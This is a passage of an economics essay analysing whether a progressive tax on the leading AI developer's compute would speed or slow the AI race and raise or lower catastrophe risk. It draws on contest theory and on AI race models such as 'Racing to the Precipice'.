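In the level all-pay contests, the two developers together spend $100, the full value of the prize. No rule for picking the winner could make them spend more in equilibrium. *Extractive Contest Design* (Kawamori, 2020) proves that total equilibrium spending cannot exceed the highest value that a contestant places on the prize.

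The tax stops raising effort once it has made the race even. At higher rates the former leader becomes the weaker side and starts to drop out, as the laggard did before. A tax of about 143% brings total expected effort back to 37.5, and higher rates slow the race. A government that knew it faced an all-pay contest and wanted less effort would have to set the tax far above the rate that evens the race and accept a new leader.

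Real races presumably lie somewhere between the lottery and the all-pay contest. A common model raises each side's effort to a power r before comparing them. The lottery has r = 1, and a higher r makes a small advantage matter more. *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players* describes three stages of the equilibrium as r rises. At first both players choose fixed efforts, then at least one has to randomize, and once r passes 2 the outcome is the same as in an all-pay contest. At r = 1.25, the 100% tax still lowers total effort, from 39.1 to 31.3. The tax begins to raise total effort somewhere between r = 1.25 and r = 2.

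A tax on the leader slows the race as a whole if luck plays a large part in who wins, but can speed it up if a slight edge decides the winner. People who expect the first developer of superintelligence to take the whole prize should worry more about the tax speeding up the race than people who expect several companies to share the market.

### When the laggard pays too

A real progressive tax would rarely exempt the leader's closest rival. If the leader paid a constant 50% and the laggard 20% (the marginal rates in the earlier hypothetical schedule), the leader's cost would rise from $1 to $1.50 and the laggard's from $2 to $2.40.

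In the lottery contest, total effort falls from 33.3 to 25.6 and the leader's chance of winning goes from 67% to 62%. In the all-pay contest, expected total effort is

V·(c1 + c2)/(2·c2²)

as long as the leader still has the lower cost. The laggard's cost appears squared in the denominator, so a small tax on the laggard can outweigh a larger one on the leader. Here the total falls from 37.5 to 33.9. With the leader's rate at 50%, the tax would raise total effort only if the laggard's rate stayed below about 12%.

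This eases some of the worry about an all-pay race. A progressive tax can level the odds a little and still reduce total effort, as long as the runner-up also pays a substantial rate. The danger is greatest when the tax threshold is just below the leader's size, so that only the leader pays. That version would also be the easiest to defend as sparing smaller companies.

A flat 20% tax on both developers reduces both efforts by a sixth in either contest, and each side spends as much as before, including the tax. A profit tax would lower V instead.

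### Spending caps and soft caps

So far we have assumed that the government charges each developer its own rate. In practice it would publish a single schedule for all developers, and the leader would pay a higher rate only because it used more compute. Economists have debated this type of rule in work on lobbying limits.

The argument began in 1998 with Che and Gale's *Caps on Political Lobbying*, which analyzed an all-pay contest between two lobbyists who value a political favor differently. If one values it at 100 and the other at 50, they behave just like the two developers above, spending 25 and 12.5 on average. Che and Gale found that a hard cap on each lobbyist's spending can increase the total.

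If the cap is 24, for instance, both lobbyists spend exactly 24 and each wins half the time. The weaker one is willing to spend that much because an even chance at a prize worth 50 is worth 25 to it. The stronger one would spend more, but the cap prevents it. Total spending is 48 instead of 37.5. A cap raises total spending only if it is between 18.75 and 25. A lower cap reduces the total, and a cap between 25 and 50 changes neither expected total spending nor the odds.

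Che and Gale suggest this could also happen outside politics, where limits on each company's research spending could increase total research spending and shorten the expected time to an innovation. Calero's hard caps on research compute could therefore backfire. A tight enough cap would still work in Che and Gale's model, but one that only stopped the leader from pulling away could make the runner-up compete much harder.

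Kaplan and Wettstein, in a comment also titled *Caps on Political Lobbying*, pointed out that many real caps are soft, meaning that anyone can exceed them at an extra cost. Baseball and basketball teams in the United States, for example, pay a luxury tax on salaries above a limit. A progressive compute tax is also a soft cap. Kaplan and Wettstein keep the all-pay contest and let the two sides value the prize differently, but give both the same cost schedule. They prove that a soft cap then reduces effort without changing either side's average spending or chance of winning.

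Each side can think of its choice as how much money to spend. When both face the same tax schedule, the side willing to spend more still gets more effort, however steeply the schedule rises. The stronger side can always outspend the weaker one, and the tax only takes a share of what they spend.

Suppose both sides pay $1 per unit of effort for the first 20 units and $2 per unit above that, because of a 100% tax on the excess. The leader values the prize at $100 and the laggard at $50. In the all-pay contest, the tax reduces the leader's average effort from 25 units to 20.5 and the laggard's from 12.5 to 10.25. Total effort drops by 18%, but the leader still wins three times out of four, so this progressive tax would not even out the odds.

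The same schedule does narrow a lottery contest slightly. A 21st unit of effort is no longer worthwhile for the leader, so it stops at exactly 20 and pays no tax. The laggard supplies 11.6 units, a little more than before. The leader's chance of winning falls from 67% to 63%, and total effort falls from 33.3 to 31.6.

In their 2006 reply, Che and Gale accept Kaplan and Wettstein's result but show that it depends on why one side is stronger. If the stronger lobbyist is better at raising money, a fine for overspending is still harder on the weaker one, who has more trouble raising the money to pay it, and total spending again stays the same. A penalty that is equally bad for both, such as a risk of prison, reduces the stronger side's relative advantage, and total costs, including the penalty, go up.

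If an AI developer leads because investors lend to it on better terms, it can also finance a tax more cheaply, so the tax may not narrow its lead. A tax on compute can narrow a lead that comes from cheaper chips. If a unit of compute costs the leader $1 and the laggard $2, a charge of $1 per unit would raise those costs to $2 and $3, and the laggard would pay one and a half times as much as the leader instead of twice as much. In the all-pay contest, this lowers the leader's chance of winning from 75% to 67% and raises the two sides' combined spending from $50 to $66.70. But that spending buys less compute because of the tax, so total effort falls from 37.5 to 27.8.

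Che and Gale's result about rising costs counts everything the contestants pay, including penalties. The pace of AI research depends on what remains of that total after subtracting the tax, so the result doesn't imply a faster race. The total might still matter to a government worried about companies becoming financially desperate.

### More than two developers

A handicap can also change who takes part. In an all-pay contest with three or more unequal contestants, normally only the strongest two make any effort. *Rigging the lobbying process* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1993) showed that a politician may raise the most money from lobbyists by excluding the one who values the prize most. Economists call this the exclusion principle.

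Suppose three developers value the prize at 100, 50 and 45, and each unit of effort costs them 1. If all can compete, the third stays out and expected total effort is 37.5. If the government bars the leader, expected total effort rises to 42.75 because the other two are closely matched. If the third developer valued the prize at only 40, barring the leader would slow the race slightly, reducing the total to 36. *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions* suggests that the potential to increase effort by excluding a leader may explain why organizers of political contests sometimes shorten the list of contenders. A tax high enough to drive the leader out would have the same effect as a ban.

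The principle does not hold in a lottery contest. With the same three developers, total effort is 38.3 when all can compete and 23.7 without the leader. Franke and colleagues show that an organizer who wants the most effort from a lottery contest would never exclude the strongest contestants and would adjust the weights so that some weak ones join. In one of their examples, four contestants have unit costs of 1, 2, 2 and 4. With equal weights and a prize of 100, the fourth makes no effort, the first wins 60% of the time, and total effort is 40. With the best weights, the fourth joins, the first wins 39% of the time, and total effort rises to 45.1.

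A tax on the leader can also draw in a new contestant. If the fourth contestant's cost were 2.8, it would stay out of the untaxed contest but join once a 100% tax raised the first contestant's cost to 2. More developers would then be active, but total effort would still be lower than before the tax.

Even with the best weights, the first contestant in Franke and colleagues' example remains the most likely winner. They find that fully levelling the contest is best only with two players. Fu and Wu's analysis helps to explain why. Each contestant's effort depends on p·(1 − p), where p is its chance of winning. With two players, this value is always the same for both, so an even contest draws the most effort from each. With three or more, the organizer has to choose whose chances to improve, and in the ordinary lottery contest a better chance draws more extra effort from a strong contestant than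 from a weak one.

Fu and Wu also show that the organizer may want to help the strong. In one example, ten contestants value the prize at amounts from 2.9 for the strongest to 2.0 for the weakest. In a lottery contest, the effort-maximizing weights favor the weakest contestant over the strongest by about 11 to 9. When r falls to 0.4, so that luck matters much more, they favor the strongest over the weakest by more than 3 to 1. When luck dominates, extra effort gains the strongest contestant little, so it doesn't have a lead safe enough to let it ease off, and a handicap would mostly discourage it.

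The more the research depends on luck, the less likely a handicap on the leader is to provoke a burst of effort from everyone else. This is some reassurance for anyone who wants to slow AI down.

Fu and Wu also compare discounts with head starts, which add a fixed bonus to a contestant's score. Giving the laggard a copy of the leader's older model would be a head start. Fu and Wu prove that an organizer who wants more effort never needs a head start, because adjusting the weights can produce the same odds with more effort. A head start helps the laggard even if it makes no effort. A government that wanted a closer race without much extra effort might therefore do better with a head start than a discount, though the head start would also spread the leader's technology.

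If the danger comes mainly from the most advanced system, the winner's effort may matter more than total effort. In the two-player lottery contest, the 100% tax on the leader lowers the winner's expected effort from 18.5 units to 12.5. In the all-pay contest, the tax raises the winner's expected effort from 29.2 to 33.3, a smaller increase than in total effort. Fu and Wu find that an organizer who wanted the most effort from the winner would keep only the two strongest contestants and let the stronger one remain the favorite.

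Franke and colleagues, unusually, consider what to do if effort is wasteful. They regard money spent on lobbying as largely unproductive, and tentatively recommend rules that stop politicians from favoring anyone, because neutral treatment reduces total spending. Their advice concerns the weights given to contestants' efforts and should not be applied to taxes, which in a lottery contest reduce total effort while leveling the odds.

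### Races that go step by step

All of these contests take place in a single round, but AI developers can watch each other's progress and adjust. Economists have a separate set of models for races of that kind. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Christopher Harris and John Vickers modelled two firms that do research in stages. Both work hardest when they are close together, and the leader works harder than the follower. As the gap grows, the follower becomes discouraged and works less, and the leader can also work less because it no longer has a close rival.

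Philippe Aghion and colleagues built on this in *Competition and Innovation* (2005). In their model, a firm that is behind must catch up with the leader before it can move ahead. Suppose two tied firms compete so fiercely that each earns only 20, while a firm one step ahead earns 100 and its rival earns nothing. Moving ahead from a tie adds 80 to a firm's profit. Catching up adds 20 at first, and if a second step ahead would raise the leader's profit to 110, it adds only 10. The reward for research is therefore largest when the firms are tied.

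The result depends on how hard firms compete when they are level. If they instead shared the market and earned 50 each, drawing level and moving ahead would each be worth 50, and the tie would no longer be special. Aghion and colleagues also note that fiercer competition discourages laggards because it reduces what they can earn by catching up.

A progressive tax would have two opposing effects in a race like this. It would make the leader's next step more expensive, as in the lottery contest. But if it let the laggard catch up, it would also make that step more valuable, because a single success would again make the difference between a large profit and a small one. The tax might therefore slow the leader while it was well ahead, only for the race to speed up once the two were level. A government could offset this by raising the rate on both developers as the gap closed, but a schedule based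 only on the amount of compute would not do so automatically.

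## Why a narrower lead can make the leader less careful

Extra effort need not increase the danger, since a developer could spend it on testing. The danger depends on how much safety effort the eventual winner gives up to win. In several models of AI races, this depends on the size of the lead, because being careful is more likely to lose a developer the race when a rival is close behind. A progressive tax that narrowed the lead could therefore raise the risk of disaster even while it slowed the race.

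### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team starts with a capability c, which it can't change during the race, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

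A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The laggard can win only by being less safe than the leader by more than Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the laggard can win with a safety just under s − Δ, and that gamble is worth about s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the laggard. So the laggard accepts defeat as long as

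s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

which simplifies to

s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as possible while still winning, so it chooses a safety of Δ/e, or 1 if its lead is larger than e. If it were any safer, the laggard would overtake it by cutting corners. The laggard never wins in this model, but the risk that it would cut corners limits how careful the leader can be.

If e = 1 and the capabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, the laggard scores 0.3 with no precautions. The leader can therefore give up 0.6 of its score for safety and still match the laggard's best (the leader wins ties in this model). Its safety is 0.6, and the risk of disaster is 40%.

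### Adding a tax

The model contains no tax, but a simple way to add one is to let it lower each team's capability by an amount T(c). This assumes that a developer facing more expensive compute ends up with a less capable system. If c1 and c2 are the two capabilities before the tax, the lead after it is

(c1 − c2) − (T(c1) − T(c2))

Only the difference between the two losses affects the lead. With e = 1 and the same two teams, the results are as follows.

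| Capability the leader loses | Capability the laggard loses | Lead after the tax | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.2, for the former laggard | 80% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.3, for the former laggard | 70% |

A tax that sets both teams back equally doesn't change the risk of disaster, however large the tax is. A tax that sets only the leader back by 0.3 raises the risk from 40% to 70%, and one that makes the teams equal leads to certain disaster, because neither can take any precautions without falling behind.

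A heavier tax puts the laggard ahead and lets it be somewhat careful. But its lead can't exceed its own capability of 0.3, so the risk never falls back below 70%. Reversing the order could reduce the risk only if the laggard began with more than half the leader's capability. A graduated tax that applied equally to both companies would not normally reverse the order, since the leader could always cut its compute to the laggard's level and pay the same tax. A reversal would probably require a tax that rises steeply at a threshold or one aimed at a single company.

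At a lower enmity of e = 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough for complete safety, so our leader could lose 0.1 of capability without becoming less safe. After that, each further 0.1 of lead lost raises the risk by 20 percentage points, compared with 10 at the higher enmity. A tax that took 0.3 from this leader would raise the risk from zero to 40%.

A government choosing a tax years in advance wouldn't know how large the lead was going to be. Armstrong and colleagues handle this by drawing each team's capability at random, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. Two teams are then µ/3 apart on average, and as long as µ is no larger than e, the average risk is

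1 − µ/(3e)

With e = 1 and µ = 0.9, the average risk is 70%. If a tax shrinks every capability by a third, µ falls to 0.6 and the average risk rises to 80%. This tax is proportional rather than progressive, but it still narrows the lead, because a third of a large capability is more than a third of a small one.

A flat tax on compute does not always add danger. If capability rises by the same amount each time compute doubles, a flat tax that cuts both developers' compute by a fifth lowers their capability by equal amounts, which is the harmless equal loss in the table.

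### Changing enmity instead of the lead

Because the leader's safety is Δ/e, halving enmity would make up for halving the lead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging or agreeing on common aims.

A profit tax might also reduce enmity, though this is another extension of the model. Enmity is the difference in value between winning and losing, divided by the difference in value between winning and disaster. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a company, losing 0 and a disaster −100, because its owners would suffer along with everyone else. Enmity is then 0.5. A 30% tax on the winner's gains lowers the value of winning to 70, which reduces enmity to 70/170, or about 0.41. With a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety would rise from 0.60 to 0.73.

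If the company thought a disaster was no worse than losing, enmity would be 1 at any tax rate. The tax would take the same share of what the company gained from winning safely and what it risked by cutting corners. So a profit tax makes this race safer only if developers would lose more than the prize in a disaster.

### When a disaster is worse than losing

Armstrong and colleagues limit enmity to 1, so a team in their model may be indifferent between a disaster and a rival's victory but would never prefer the disaster. Such indifference seems strange if the disaster is human extinction, and one might hope that sensible leaders would stay careful in a close race.

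In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states can either pause or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, which can be much worse than defeat. Their formula gives the conditions under which the frontrunner pauses in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about the technology (0.1 on their scale) and a rival that is already racing. With a lead of 0.3, the frontrunner pauses even if it thinks a catastrophe is no worse than losing. With a lead of 0.1, it pauses only if a catastrophe is at least 4.3 times as bad as a safe victory is good. With no lead, the figure is 8.9 times.

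Fear of catastrophe can therefore keep a leader careful, but the fear must be much greater when the rival is close. Under the same formula, a laggard becomes more willing to pause as it catches up, which is one reason catching up lowers the risk in other models.

### A company that spends its lead on safety

Anthropic, a leading developer, has published a rule that works somewhat like this. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company promises to delay development and deployment as needed when it has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The promise holds until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead." A tax that narrowed Anthropic's lead would shorten the delay it has committed to.

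An earlier version of the policy applied whether or not the company had a lead. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic had pledged to stop training at a given level of capability unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, and one executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead."

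This is decent evidence that people at one company, Anthropic, think about leads in roughly the way the model assumes. It is weaker evidence about what the company would do, since Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. It also promises to match its competitors' precautions, whether or not it is ahead, if all competitors with highly capable models have strong precautions. So if its rivals were careful, a narrower lead might not make Anthropic less careful.

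### What the teams know about each other

A narrower lead can make the leader less careful only if the leader knows how close the laggard is. Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even that. With two teams, a team that knows only its own capability sets its safety at s = c/(1 + e), capped at 1, so only a team with low capability takes large risks. Teams that don't know even their own capability all choose the same safety, µ/(2e), also capped at 1.

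The average risk for two teams with enmity of 1 comes out as follows.

| Highest possible capability, µ | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 55% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

A high µ means that capability matters a lot compared with cutting corners, which makes the race safer in every column. It also creates a gap between the last two columns. When capabilities are private, a winner is dangerous only if its capability is low, which means both teams drew low numbers. When capabilities are public, a winner can be dangerous at any level of capability, as long as the teams are close together. As µ grows, the probability of two low draws falls faster than the probability of two similar draws.

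Even in this model, public knowledge of capabilities can reduce risk. With enmity of 0.5 and µ = 0.4, the average risk is 73% if capabilities are public and 82% if they are private.

This could matter for a compute tax, because the tax authority would have to find out how much compute each developer used. If it published the figures, or if companies could work out their rivals' tax bills from their accounts, developers would learn how close their rivals were. Keeping tax returns confidential would prevent some of this disclosure.

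### How decisiveness changes the result

In a real race, the developer with the higher score might still lose through bad luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the same capabilities, safety levels and enmity but make the winner partly a matter of chance. If one side's score is higher by k, it wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−m·k))

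where m is the decisiveness of the race. A side that is ahead by 0.1 wins 55% of the time when m = 2, 65% when m = 6 and 88% when m = 20. As m grows without limit, the higher score wins for certain and the model becomes the earlier one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners raises the odds of winning by more. They prove this for races where capabilities are private or unknown, except where the risk is already zero. For races where capabilities are public, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is riskier than an extremely indecisive one, and they use simulations for the range between.

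They also find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness (m) is high. In their main simulation, with enmity of 0.9 and µ = 1.44, this happens above m = 6. Below that, it is safer for the two sides to know their relative positions.

The disagreement with Armstrong and colleagues comes from the assumption that the higher score always wins. Under that assumption, two sides that discover they are level both abandon precautions, because the smallest edge decides the winner. If luck plays a part, a small edge barely changes the odds, so both sides can be more careful even when they know they are level. Private information does less to make the race safer. A side with low capability suspects that it is well behind and still cuts corners in the hope of winning, and its safety improves only slowly as decisiveness falls. With public information, a side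 that is far behind can also see that cutting corners is pointless.

Their model has no tax either, but we can put the two teams from the tax example into it, with public capabilities and an enmity of 1, and calculate the risk at each lead.

| Decisiveness, m | Lead of 0.6 | Lead of 0.3 | No lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 6% | 0% |
| 4 | 35% | 46% | 50% |
| 6 | 46% | 61% | 67% |
| 20 | 50% | 76% | 90% |
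| Unlimited, as in Armstrong and colleagues | 40% | 70% | 100% |

When decisiveness (m) is 4 or more, a tax that narrows the lead from 0.6 to 0.3 still raises the risk, though by 11 percentage points at m = 4 instead of 30 in the extreme case. At m = 2, the same tax slightly lowers the risk. The leader then takes full precautions at every lead, so all the danger comes from a laggard that cuts corners and sometimes wins. Helping the laggard catch up gives it less reason to cut corners.

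So the warning about narrow leads depends on a fairly decisive race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives some idea of how much decisiveness might matter. In the main scenario, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, and three labs race with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Halving the decisiveness reduces that chance to 49%, and doubling the decisiveness raises it to 81%. Gan chose the decisiveness that would make the labs race at an assumed speed, so these figures are illustrations rather than estimates. The three labs are also identical, their safety spending is fixed, and the danger comes from how fast they go. Gan notes that unequal labs or visible leads could change the results.

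Emery-Xu and colleagues cite two Cold War races as support. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, the United States could see that it was slightly behind, gave its own program higher priority and launched a satellite four months later. In the missile race, Soviet capabilities were secret and US Air Force estimates greatly exaggerated them. By 1961 the United States had built 40 long-range missiles, and the Soviet Union had only 4. These cases fit the idea that governments react to what they believe about the gap. But they provide little evidence about whether a close race made anyone less careful, because building missiles quickly is not the same as having poor safety.

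### Buying safety and performance with compute

In both of these models, developers simply have a certain capability. A compute tax would work by changing what they buy, and Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model that purchase directly. Each developer buys compute at a price r and divides it between performance and safety. If it uses Xp units for performance and Xs units for safety, it produces

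p = B·Xp^β

s = A·Xs^α/p^θ

B and A measure how productive the developer is at each task. The exponents β and α measure how quickly results improve with more compute. With an exponent of 0.5, four times the compute gives twice the result. The last parameter, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. At θ = 1, doubling performance halves the safety that a given amount of safety compute produces. At θ = 0, performance doesn't affect how hard safety is, and if θ is negative, higher-performing systems are easier to make safe.

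Safety here is the odds against causing a disaster, so s = 3 means a 75% chance of avoiding one. The race is a lottery contest, with performance in place of effort. A safe win is worth 1, and a disaster costs each developer d, whoever causes it. A developer's expected payoff is

(chance of winning with no disaster) − d × (chance of a disaster) − r × (Xs + Xp)

Jensen and colleagues calculate the risk of disaster in two ways. In their main version, every developer can cause a disaster whether or not it wins. If two developers each have a 75% chance of not causing one, the chance of avoiding disaster is 56%. In the alternative, only the winner can cause a disaster, so the chance of avoiding it is 75%.

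The equations can't be solved with a formula, so a computer program searches for an equilibrium, where neither developer can do better by changing its plan alone. The program starts with a guess at what each developer buys, then repeatedly works out each one's best response to the other's last choice until the choices stop changing.

Jensen and colleagues support each general claim by solving the model at a finite set of parameter values and checking that the claim holds at every one. There could be exceptions between the values they tested. They put "proofs" in quotation marks and describe the claims as robust observations about the model.

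### A price rise for everyone

The first claim is that when identical developers all pay the same price, raising that price makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β.

To see why, suppose that a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by the same factor. Its safety compute now achieves more, but its system is also more powerful and harder to make safe. If it multiplies its compute by k, its safety changes by a factor of

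k^(α − θβ)

When θ is greater than α/β, the exponent is negative and extra compute makes a developer more dangerous, so higher prices reduce the danger by making developers buy less. When θ is smaller than α/β, extra compute makes developers safer, so the same price rise makes them less safe.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the dividing line is θ = 1, and a developer with 3 to 1 odds of avoiding disaster responds to a tax by halving both kinds of compute. If θ = 2, its odds improve to 4.2 to 1, and its chance rises from 75% to 81%. If θ = 0.5, its odds worsen to 2.5 to 1, and its chance falls to 72%. A developer might also change how it divides its compute, so the real effect could be larger or smaller.

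A tax that doesn't change the lead can therefore still change the risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, the risk stays the same if all teams lose the same amount of capability. It would be very useful to know θ. Jensen and colleagues suggest that it might be low or even negative for driverless cars, because few people would buy a car that performs well but isn't safe. They think safety and performance probably do conflict for AI. Even if they do, θ may not exceed α/β.

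### Helping the stronger or the weaker developer

Suppose one developer is better at turning compute into performance, and so has a higher B. A government can lower the price of compute for that developer or for its rival. The third claim is about which subsidy leads to more safety.

| Who can cause a disaster | Difficulty of making better systems safe | Safer subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Either developer | Low θ | To the weaker developer |
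| Either developer | High θ | To the stronger developer |
| Only the winner | θ below −1 | To the weaker developer |
| Only the winner | θ above −1 | To the stronger developer |

When θ is high, improving performance greatly reduces safety, so both developers are reluctant to spend much on safety while they are competing closely. A subsidy for the stronger developer widens its lead and relieves some of the competitive pressure, so that developer shifts spending toward safety. The weaker developer would be more likely to use a subsidy to compete. This reasoning is similar to that of the earlier models, even though a lottery contest is much less decisive.

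When θ is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety anyway. Widening the gap then mainly pushes the weaker one to invest less in safety to keep up. In the version of the model where either developer can cause a disaster, the weaker one's carelessness matters even when it loses, so helping it can be safer.

The claim is about which of two subsidies is better, and even the better one can be worse than no subsidy. Jensen and colleagues plot an example in which the stronger developer has twice its rival's B and a subsidy halves the price of compute. No subsidy is safest at high values of θ, but subsidizing only the stronger developer is best at somewhat lower values.

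The second claim is that a government can bring the chance of avoiding a disaster as close to 100% as it likes by subsidizing one developer's compute heavily enough, provided that developers would suffer some harm from a disaster. As that developer's compute gets cheaper, safety at first gets worse unless θ is low, because the developer buys more performance. Eventually its rival can barely compete, and the developer can use its cheap compute for safety. This assumes that developers value performance only for winning. If they also profit from more advanced AI when they have no competition, even a completely dominant developer might not be so careful.

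It also matters whether the leader is the more careful developer. The fourth claim is that, when only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidize a developer that thinks safety is difficult than one that thinks it is easy, provided that their beliefs are far enough apart. If the difference is small, the same subsidy can do harm. Jensen and colleagues also consider developers that disagree about how bad a disaster would be. In that case, helping the less worried developer is often safer, because a comfortable lead gives it less reason to cut corners, and the worried one won't sacrifice much safety to catch up. So a government couldn't assume that taxing a reckless leader, or sparing a responsible one, would reduce the risk.

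### A tax on the leader's compute

Even if helping the leader is safer, these results don't imply that taxing it is more dangerous. Taxing the leader reduces total compute, while subsidizing the laggard increases it. The third claim only compares subsidies with each other. The second claim depends on one developer having nearly free compute, which taxing its rivals could not provide.

In this model, a tax on the leader alone would lower total performance, and it would narrow the gap as long as the leader stayed in front. Jensen and colleagues did not test such a tax, but combining the claims suggests how these two effects might interact.

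If θ is greater than α/β, lower performance makes the leader's system easier to make safe, but the narrower gap leaves the leader less room to be careful. The tax could therefore reduce or raise the risk, depending on which effect is stronger. The effects also conflict if θ is very low and either developer can cause a disaster, because the narrower gap gives the weaker developer less reason to cut corners, but the leader has less compute for safety.

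The tax looks worst at intermediate values of θ, below α/β but still high enough for a closer race to do harm. If α equals β and only the winner can cause a disaster, this range is from −1 to 1. Within it, the leader loses compute that would have made it safer and also faces more pressure to cut corners.

Taxing compute is most promising when θ is high, because lower performance would then mean more safety. But a flat tax on every developer would also lower performance, and it probably wouldn't narrow the gap much. If the aim is to prevent a disaster, charging the leader a higher rate needs further justification in this model, such as evidence that the leader's extra compute is especially dangerous or that a laggard becomes more careful as it catches up.

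## When a narrower lead makes the race safer

A laggard that expects to lose may cut corners on safety, and it might stop doing so once it catches up. In models that let the laggard choose whether to cut corners, or that let rivals respond to each other over time, a narrower lead can reduce the risk of disaster. None of these models includes a tax, so applying them to one is again an extrapolation.

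### A laggard that gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to be first to use a powerful technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and some chance of moving up a level in each period. It can deploy the technology in any period or wait until it knows more. At level 1, it can deploy only a basic version, which it barely understands. At level 2, it can deploy either a safer basic version with the same power or an advanced version that it barely understands. At level 3, it has mastered the technology and can win without risk.

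The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both states −1. Here e is enmity, on the same scale as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Because e is always below 1, each state would rather lose than cause a disaster.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laggard at level 1 can deploy the basic version with a 40% chance of winning, a 20% chance of disaster and a 40% chance that nothing happens. If the laggard is sure to lose by waiting, then waiting is worth −e, where e is the enmity. Deploying is worth −0.2 − 0.4e, because the laggard still loses if nothing happens. At an enmity of 0.5, deploying is worth −0.40 and waiting −0.50, so the laggard deploys. At an enmity of 0.3, deploying is worth −0.32 and waiting −0.30, so it waits.

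A weak laggard also holds back. If its version had only a 10% chance of winning and the same 20% chance of disaster, deploying would be worth −0.55 at an enmity of 0.5. In this simplified calculation, the laggard gambles when

enmity × (chance that deploying ends the race, by victory or disaster) > chance of disaster

Once the laggard catches up, it wins half the time if both states wait, so it has less to lose by waiting. It also understands the basic version better. Suppose the chance of disaster from that version falls to 2% and the chance of winning rises to 58%. The advanced version has a 60% chance of winning and a 20% chance of disaster, and each state has a 25% chance of moving up a level after each period. Solving the full model with these numbers gives the following risks.

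| Enmity | What the laggard does | What the leader does | Risk of disaster starting one level apart | Risk of disaster starting tied at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Waits | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.08 | Waits | Waits | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| 0.3 | Waits | Deploys the basic version | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| 0.5 | Deploys the basic version | Deploys the advanced version | 25% | 3.1% |

At the highest enmity, the leader causes about 21 of the 25 percentage points of danger. It rushes out its advanced version partly because the laggard might otherwise win or cause a disaster first. Once the two are level, both use the safer basic version.

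Stafford and colleagues prove that a tie is safer than a gap only when both enmity and the power of the basic version are high enough. The proof assumes that the basic version is quite safe at level 2, that the barely understood versions are moderately dangerous, and that knowledge grows either very slowly or very quickly. Their numerical results suggest that the pattern holds more generally. It also appears with more than two racers, and when a disaster harms only the state that caused it. When the model has several equilibria, they use the safest one, so real rivals could end up in a more dangerous one.

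### Where a levelling tax would fit

In the last row of the table, a tax that let the laggard catch up before the race began would cut the risk from 25% to 3%. At an enmity of 0.08, the same tax would raise the risk from 1.3% to 3.1%, because tied states deploy something while states with a gap between them wait. At an enmity of 0.3, it would make almost no difference.

Even in the favorable case, the tax has to work early. At an enmity of 0.5, the race ends in the first period 92% of the time, so a tax that closed the gap over several years would probably work too late. A tax that only partly closed the gap could also turn a hopeless laggard into a capable one, and Stafford and colleagues warn that such a laggard becomes more reckless as it starts to catch up. They say outsiders might reduce the danger by helping the laggard draw level or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard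 gives up, but they caution against making either a general policy. In their model, more enmity never makes the race safer, and they suggest that reducing it may work better.

It is hard to say which row describes today's AI companies. If their managers think a disaster would be far worse than losing to a competitor, enmity is low and a levelling tax would help little. If they see disaster mainly as another way to go out of business, enmity is close to 1, and a trailing company with a capable model has much more reason to take risks.

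A government might also spend the tax revenue on making the laggard's technology safer, but in this model that can backfire. In one example that Stafford and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.3, the laggard deploys only if its version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Reducing that chance from 18% to 16% would therefore make the race more dangerous, because the laggard would start deploying. The reduction would have to be much larger to offset the added danger.

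### Two firms and a safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold moves forward at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, as safety research and institutions improve. While the leader's capability is at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Above it, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This risk can grow as the leader gets further ahead of the threshold.

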